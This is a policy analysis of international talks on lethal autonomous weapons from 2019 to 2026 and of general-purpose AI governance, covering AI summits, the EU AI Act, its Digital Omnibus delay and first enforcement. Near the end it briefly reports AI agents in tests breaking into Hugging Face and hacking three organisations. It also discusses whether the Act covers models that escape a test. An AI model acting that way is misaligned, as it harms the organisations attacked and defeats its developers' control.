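The CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles in November 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce them in full in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, and should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire it. Policymakers should avoid describing the technology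 in human terms or hampering its peaceful uses.

The only new principle in 2019 was that "human–machine interaction" should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. The amount of interaction required depends on the circumstances and the weapon. Under the principles, an army could send an autonomous drone to patrol a valley if its lawyers had reviewed the weapon and a commander answered for the result. The principles do not limit how long the drone may search, how wide an area it may cover or whether it may attack people.

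The principles therefore mostly restate duties that states already had, and the group adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". France and Germany nevertheless presented them as a political declaration through their Alliance for Multilateralism, which Article 36 (2019) criticised them for doing.

### What governments wanted

Delegates grouped their proposals under much the same headings from 2018 to 2021, although some governments moved between them.

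| Position | Main supporters | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 29 states by August 2019, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Prohibit fully autonomous weapons before armies deploy them |
| Two-tier treaty | The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a growing number of states in 2021 | Prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest |
| Political declaration or code of conduct | France and Germany; the United States in 2021 | Written commitments without legal force |
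| Existing law is enough | Russia throughout; Australia, Israel and the United States in 2019 | No new legal rules, but perhaps better reviews of new weapons |

The proposals for a ban and for a two-tier treaty overlapped, because many supporters of a ban also wanted rules for the weapons it would not cover. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. By 2021, binding rules had broad support, including from the African Union's 55 members, the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, and China.

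The ICRC joined them in May 2021. Its view carried weight because it had done the groundwork for the laser ban. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that the ICRC proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and never people. Under this rule, the patrolling drone could still attack tanks, but not foot soldiers or a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that the ICRC's limits had a sound legal basis.

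Delegates came closer to agreeing on the outline of the two tiers. France and Germany had suggested that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones, but several delegations thought nobody could reliably distinguish the two. Most preferred to regulate how armies use the weapons, and agreement was emerging to prohibit any autonomous weapon that an army could not use in compliance with humanitarian law.

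That prohibition would add little, since using such a weapon is already illegal. The group did not settle the harder question of whether to prohibit weapons whose effects are inherently unpredictable or that work without meaningful human control.

In 2019 the United States said no further legal measures were necessary, but in 2021 it promoted a code of conduct. Russia's position changed less. It was willing to accept a manual or a compendium of existing law, but opposed new norms. Klare (2022) writes in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that both countries advocated a code of conduct, but Bruun's more detailed account shows that their positions differed.

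### Definitions and "human control"

Delegates discussed the definition of an autonomous weapon at nearly every session. In 2018 some said the talks did not concern existing weapons, while others said autonomous weapons already existed. Ships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and these meet the definition Heyns used. A delegate who wants to keep these guns has to narrow the definition or write an exemption.

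Some governments proposed definitions much narrower than the one Heyns used. In 2019 India suggested that the key feature might be a weapon's ability to learn by itself or redefine its mission. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. In 2018 Russia wanted to discuss only future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence. A treaty on those terms would have left out the patrolling drone, which needs only to recognise a tank. India, Israel and Russia also insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other delegations wanted to drop it, because a weapon can break the law without killing anyone.

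States also disagreed over the phrase "human control". Most preferred it, but Australia argued that people could interpret "control" in contradictory ways. The United States proposed "human judgment", the wording of its 2012 directive. Other governments offered compromises such as human supervision, involvement, responsibility and authority. In the case of the patrolling drone, a commander who studies the valley, concludes that it holds no civilian vehicles and launches the drone has exercised judgment. Whether the commander also has control depends on whether control requires somebody to be able to follow the drone and call it back.

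The dispute over human control peaked in August 2019, in a session that ran past 3 a.m. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, reports that the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to any mention of human control, though the French armed forces minister had used the phrase approvingly that year. At American insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the session's final report, although the group's 2018 report had used it. Russia also maintained that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, which frustrated other delegations.

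### Honest difficulty or delay

Ray Acheson, who leads Reaching Critical Will, thinks the arguments over words were a way of stalling. In Acheson's view, a few governments were already developing the weapons and wanted to prevent discussion of the concepts a ban would depend on. Acheson is a campaigner, so the account needs checking against those governments' other actions.

One real difficulty was that autonomy is a matter of degree, so a weapon may navigate by itself but leave firing to a person. Another was that humanitarian law does not mention human control. Switzerland and the Netherlands, which had no obvious interest in delay, also disagreed with the ICRC. The American preference for "judgment" was older than the talks, so American diplomats did not invent it to obstruct them. Parson's warning about overly broad names applies here too.

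Governments did not need to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before negotiating. Chile argued in 2021 that they could leave the definition until treaty negotiations began, as delegates had done with laser weapons in 1995. Autonomous weapons would probably have taken longer because the subject is broader, but a mandate to negotiate would at least have given delegates a reason to settle the wording.

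In 2019 almost every state wanted 30 meeting days over the next two years. Russia alone opposed this and argued for 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The finances may have been a real concern, but a government that honestly finds a subject difficult should want more time to discuss it. Russia wanted less time and also resisted a wider mandate, which suggests it was trying to delay the talks.

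The evidence on the United States is more mixed. The United States submitted working papers, offered alternative wording and agreed that rules should focus on how armies use the weapons, but it did not accept a mandate to negotiate binding law. Its diplomats seem to have wanted an agreement that would leave American weapons programmes alone. So although the weapons were difficult to define, the main obstacle was that several military powers did not want a treaty under any definition.

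### The Sixth Review Conference

The group had until the review conference of December 2021 to make recommendations. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that governments record the progress so far in a political declaration and then work towards an instrument regulating the weapons. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that merely repeated the guiding principles would be too weak. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

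On 8 December, the last day of the group's final session, delegates removed the substantive text and a proposed mandate to "negotiate an instrument" from the draft report. The version they adopted made no recommendation about future work. The chair attached the deleted material as a personal summary, which had less standing than the report.

The review conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December, adopted a compromise that governments had reached in private consultations. Under the new mandate, the group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing protocols as one example. The group could therefore discuss a protocol but had no instruction to negotiate one. It would meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

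Accounts differ on who blocked a stronger result. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) names the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Klare blames mainly Russia and the United States, and The Japan Times lists Japan first. Bruun reports that many delegations thought Russia had been a major obstacle. The consensus rule makes blame hard to assign, because once one government has objected, others that agree with it can stay quiet.

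Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Austria warned that the mandate was so broad that it could lead to long discussions. The American delegation replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateral diplomacy meant continuing to work until everyone agreed (Acheson 2021, *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*).

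The case was at stage 1 at the end of 2021, because the guiding principles are an agreed but non-binding text. Some binding rules also applied. Humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons like any other weapons, and the 2012 directive bound the American armed forces, though the Department of Defense could rewrite it.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the end of the conference that they were willing to seek a treaty elsewhere. One possibility was the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text over the objections of military powers. Another was a separate conference like the one that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Two years earlier, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin had observed that such a process would need a government to lead and help pay for it, and that no obvious candidate had come forward.

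## Autonomous weapons talks, 2022–2026

The mandate of December 2021 allowed the Group of Governmental Experts to discuss a protocol on autonomous weapons but not to negotiate one. By September 2026 the group had agreed on a detailed non-binding text, and a majority of the CCW's 128 parties wanted to turn it into a treaty, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". At the Seventh Review Conference that November, governments instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

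### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

The group met for ten days in 2022 and ten in 2023, and its 2023 report went a little further than the eleven guiding principles. Delegates agreed that armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and that, where necessary, armies should limit what such weapons can attack, for how long and over what area.

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the group a new mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). They added the phrase "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or a manual. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore work on the same draft as those that wanted one, without either side giving up its position.

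The group's mandate ran for three years, longer than any before it. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but it needed the full three years.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. In 2024 he proposed a "rolling text", a single draft that he rewrote after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, revisions during the March 2025 session, a new version in May, and two rewrites of the first part on successive days in September. In den Bosch presented further changes to observers online in January 2026 (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

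Because delegates worked from a single draft, a government that disliked a phrase had to propose other wording instead of debating the concept for a whole session. But the talks required consensus, so if one government refused to accept a paragraph on the last day, the others had a strong reason to drop it.

The group held 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year, which brought its total since 2017 to about 97 days. On the final day, 4 September 2026, diplomats still doubted that there would be an agreement because of American and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair "stopped the clock", which lets a meeting run past its official end, and called delegates back for 7.30 that evening. They adopted the report by consensus.

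### The September 2026 report

After twelve years of argument, the group agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon based on what the weapon can do. Delegates considered but did not adopt proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or main function, according to the chair's remarks in a UN session transcript.

The description covers a drone that can search a valley and decide for itself which tanks to attack, but not one that can destroy only a column of tanks a commander has already identified, because a person chose that group of targets. The description is close to the definition Heyns used in 2013 and much broader than the versions India and Russia had once suggested.

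The group also settled a long dispute over whether to use "human control", which most states preferred, or "human judgment", the American phrase. The report uses both, requiring "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law. It also covers measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, the need for users to understand the weapon's likely effects, and accountability. France told the conference's preparatory committee that the text kept the two-tier structure of prohibiting some weapons and regulating others, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

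None of this created new law. Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, that the references to control do not require constant human supervision, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. A government that read the report this way could accept every paragraph without changing anything in its armed forces.

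In its report, the group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. The group did not recommend negotiations.

### What dropped out in the last week

Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs from a text it had worked on for three years. Austria did not name the delegations, but *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) names the United States and Russia. It also quotes a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts".

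Several governments listed what they thought the report still lacked.

| Subject | Missing, according to | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Panama | Practical guidance on how to exercise control and judgment |
| Ethics | Panama | Ethical considerations |
| Changes to a weapon | France and the United States | Rules on when to repeat a legal review |
| Behaviour during a mission | France | Limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters |
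| Testing | France | Technical standards for tests and evaluations |
| Existing law | United States | More detail on how humanitarian law applies |

The group may never have agreed on wording for some of these gaps. The United States said it had run out of time on several of them. The French list suggests this was partly true, since France was willing to negotiate an instrument. But Switzerland regretted that elements it considered central "could not be retained", which supports Austria's account that the group removed text it already had.

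Russia welcomed the report and said its position on regulation "remains unchanged". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important, although in 2019 it had objected to any mention of the phrase, and said each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia wanted the group to continue as a discussion forum. Austria, which spoke soon afterwards, argued that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve any of the questions the group had left open.

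### Proposals for the next mandate

Governments then had about ten weeks to decide what the group should do in 2027.

| Government | Proposal or stated position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol, all in 2027 |
| Peru, as committee chair | 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
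| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Britain | A new mandate that builds on the September report and keeps its broad support |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Russia | Further discussion, with no new legal rules |

The seven-state proposal set a deadline for a treaty, which none of the group's mandates had done, and called on the group to build on the September elements. It did not specify which weapons to prohibit. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, released his own draft on 23 October. It allowed an extra year, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

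France and Germany had changed position since 2021, when they favoured a political declaration. In September France had told the preparatory committee that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Britain, by contrast, spoke mostly about preserving agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats later named the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that resisted binding rules.

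In September the United States asked for more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. These would help a group drafting a treaty, but they would also suit one writing guidelines for five years, as the American delegation proposed in November.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, especially the EU, speak. Russia then blocked the agenda, and the dispute over observers disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

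Governments got around the objection by holding closed, informal meetings. This saved the conference but excluded the observers, as Russia had wanted. On the Wednesday, the ICRC published an appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

Early in the week a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed.

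| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", later without the presumption |
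| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold clearly prefers a treaty and writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International. But according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni also told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate" in the deal, which negotiators announced at 4.30 a.m.

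Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions before Russia had agreed to anything. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Delegates heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no compromise that mentioned negotiations could have succeeded that night. The majority could have refused the weaker text, but the group would then have had no mandate.

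The autonomous weapons group's mandate does not commit it to writing a treaty, which probably matters more than the mandate's weaker verb. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty. The autonomous weapons group has to draft an "instrument", and its members will recommend only at the end whether the parties should make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. Opponents can therefore block the text during drafting and its legal form afterwards.

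### Rival verdicts

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that the outcome could also be viewed pessimistically. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as his deadline, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

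The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The sequence of mandates gives the Swiss view some support, because each one brought the group closer to a finished text. Governments asked the group to draw up "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and the instrument itself in 2026. Thöni expects the next round to sort out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

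The campaigners are right that the new mandate does not commit anyone to a treaty. No mandate since 2021 has required any government to accept a legal obligation, and Russia's delegation gave no sign in September that more work would change its mind. But the Swiss can fairly say that the group may produce a draft that treaty supporters could use, whether or not the CCW adopts it.

### Support for a treaty

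The counts below measure different things, so they do not form a single upward trend, although campaigners often cite the growing number of states that want rules.

| Date | States | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | States that jointly declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | States that had by then expressed the same readiness |
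| October 2026 | 130 | States that had signalled support for a new treaty |
| November 2026 | 98 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one |

The first two numbers are the easiest to compare, and they show a real increase within a year. The August figure, from Stop Killer Robots (2026), means just over half of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate on the group's text. The November figure covers a looser category. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters, but Jurist reports that the campaign also counted states that were only open to the idea.

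The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023 because no single state can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on the subject every year since.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Open consultations in New York |
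| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, but the resolutions now make a stronger request. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2026 resolution.

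The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution did not call for a binding instrument. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, but according to the EU diplomats, all four resisted binding rules three weeks later.

Support for rules therefore rose, but their legal status barely changed. The case was at stage 1 at the end of 2021 and remains there. The September elements are far more detailed than the eleven principles, but neither is binding. The binding limits on these weapons are still humanitarian law and national rules, such as the American directive that the Pentagon revised in January 2023.

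### Leaving the consensus forum

Armies may not wait for the group's 2028 report before deploying autonomous weapons. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not in large numbers, and campaigners point to Ukraine and Gaza. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine that involved autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The chance to set rules before these weapons are widely used is shrinking, and Løvold concludes that governments that want legal limits must now look outside the CCW.

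Governments have twice before moved weapons talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), first over landmines. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted a text, and a conference in Oslo adopted it in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign after the other governments refused.

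Talks on cluster munitions followed a similar path. These weapons are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which lie unexploded until somebody disturbs them. In November 2006, after the CCW's review conference rejected a mandate to negotiate a ban, Norway announced its own talks.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting outside the CCW | October 1996 | February 2007 |
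| Treaty adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Treaty in force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major military powers outside | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |

The governments that negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties had a text for each within about fifteen months, because they did not need the consent of the states that most wanted to keep the weapons. Parties to the landmine treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. The treaties also affected some outsiders. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate as one reason.

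The major powers kept their right to use cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Russia has used both widely in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and that year it and four other European states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

Moving negotiations out of the CCW also made agreement within it harder. In 2011 the United States promoted a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, many of them parties to the full ban, opposed it because it would have given legal cover to newer ones. The talks collapsed, so the largest holders of cluster munitions accepted no limits. Opponents preferred this outcome to a treaty that made the weapons look acceptable.

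A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would in some respects be harder to achieve than the landmine treaty was. Campaigners against mines could show governments thousands of people who had lost limbs, and everyone knew what a landmine was. The evidence of harm from autonomous weapons is still thin, and the group agreed only a working description of them in September. Armies also expect autonomy to become more useful, so a small state that gave it up might worry about a neighbour that had not. The European withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that such worries can lead states to abandon a ban even after decades.

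Supporters of a treaty also disagree about leaving the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because only the CCW brings the major military powers together with everyone else. India, Japan and South Korea also preferred to stay. But a separate process now has plausible leaders, which it lacked in 2019. The seven states that proposed a protocol in October include Austria, which drafted the landmine text, and Ireland, which hosted the final talks on cluster munitions.

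Panama raised article 8 of the CCW as another possibility at the preparatory committee. Under that article, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can have a conference called on a new protocol. Russia could not stop such a conference from meeting, but delegates would still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

If that fails, states could take the group's draft to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, and it entered into force in December 2014. The treaty binds only the states that join, and neither Russia nor the United States has ratified it. But its supporters already had a text that all the major powers had helped to write, so they did not have to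 start again.

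## General-purpose AI, 2023–2026

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, and companies build chatbots and other products on them. Companies released chatbots to the public before most governments had acted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months an estimated 100 million people were using it. Governments held their first summit on the dangers of general-purpose models a year after the release.

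Officials could still set conditions for the release of systems stronger than any now available, because developers train and test these systems before outsiders can use them. Testing can also do harm. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to Fortune (2026).

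### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models, and leading developers agreed to cooperate with testing before release.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the most specific promises. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

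France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 meeting, the AI Action Summit. The resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, like those of earlier summits, covered only civil uses, so military AI stayed with the weapons talks in Geneva. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the statement, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector. Chesterman writes that many attendees thought the event was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

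The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement in Paris. DW (2025) reported that the US vice president, JD Vance, warned there against "excessive regulation". Britain objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons, although people often cite their refusals together as a single retreat from safety. Both later renamed their safety institutes.

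In Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration on AI, and three more countries joined later. The signatories included the United States, Britain and China. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration listed voluntary initiatives but contained no concrete commitments.

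In Delhi, AI companies also promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Fortune (2026) described these as safety commitments, but neither concerned dangerous capabilities, the main subject of the companies' promises in Seoul.

| Summit | Governments that signed | Leading AI powers that did not | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models |
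| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | United States, Britain | Open and sustainable AI, investment |
| Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries at first | None | Spreading the benefits of AI |

More governments signed as the texts asked less of them. The broader membership still had some value, because a UN advisory body had found in 2024 that about a hundred countries belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives. Many of these countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse, so a larger meeting was likely to talk more about benefits. The declarations and the company promises are at stage 1. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

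### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The EU started work on its AI law before chatbots became popular. In October 2020, EU leaders asked the European Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and setting strict rules for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. For some other systems, it only required that people be told they were dealing with AI.

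General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can sort job applications and write poems. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, EU governments agreed their position on the proposal. During the negotiations that followed, the Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had AI start-ups they hoped would compete with American companies, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models. Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December after three days of talks. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025.

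The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by capability, and officials use computing power as a rough test. Under Commission guidelines, a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The model's provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

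The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

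A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. This code is backed by a statute, unlike the American privacy codes of the 1990s, so Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

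On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes to the AI Act intended to help simplify EU digital law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so legislators had less than nine months to postpone them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

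| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged | 4 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged | 3 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market | 3 |
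| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 | 2 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | 2 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the original Act | December 2026 | 3 |

The Act has been in force since 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet, so they are closer to stage 2 than stage 3.

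The Commission justified the delay by saying that companies needed technical standards before the rules applied. The lack of standards was a real problem because a company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's updated briefing, *AI Act* (2025). Legislators replaced the original date with fixed new ones, so the delay will end on those dates unless they vote to change them.

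The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed these demands without correcting them. Critics of the delay can point out that employers and banks already use such systems, and that 16 more months will let the systems become more entrenched. Both complaints are fair, since the Omnibus changed the dates far more than the duties. It also shows that governments can quickly revise a detailed law when they want to weaken or postpone it, which Thierer's account of frozen rules would not predict.

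### The first enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can also require access to a model's source code.

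On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

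After the summer's hacking incidents, the office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies further requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a harder legal question, whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test.

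If the models were unreleased, the companies can rely on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is put on the market. The Commission can point out that Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that the Article 2 exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never intended to test in the real world. The Commission's position is easier to defend for a model that was already on sale. For unreleased models, the answer will decide whether the Act governs the most capable systems before release, when officials know least about them.

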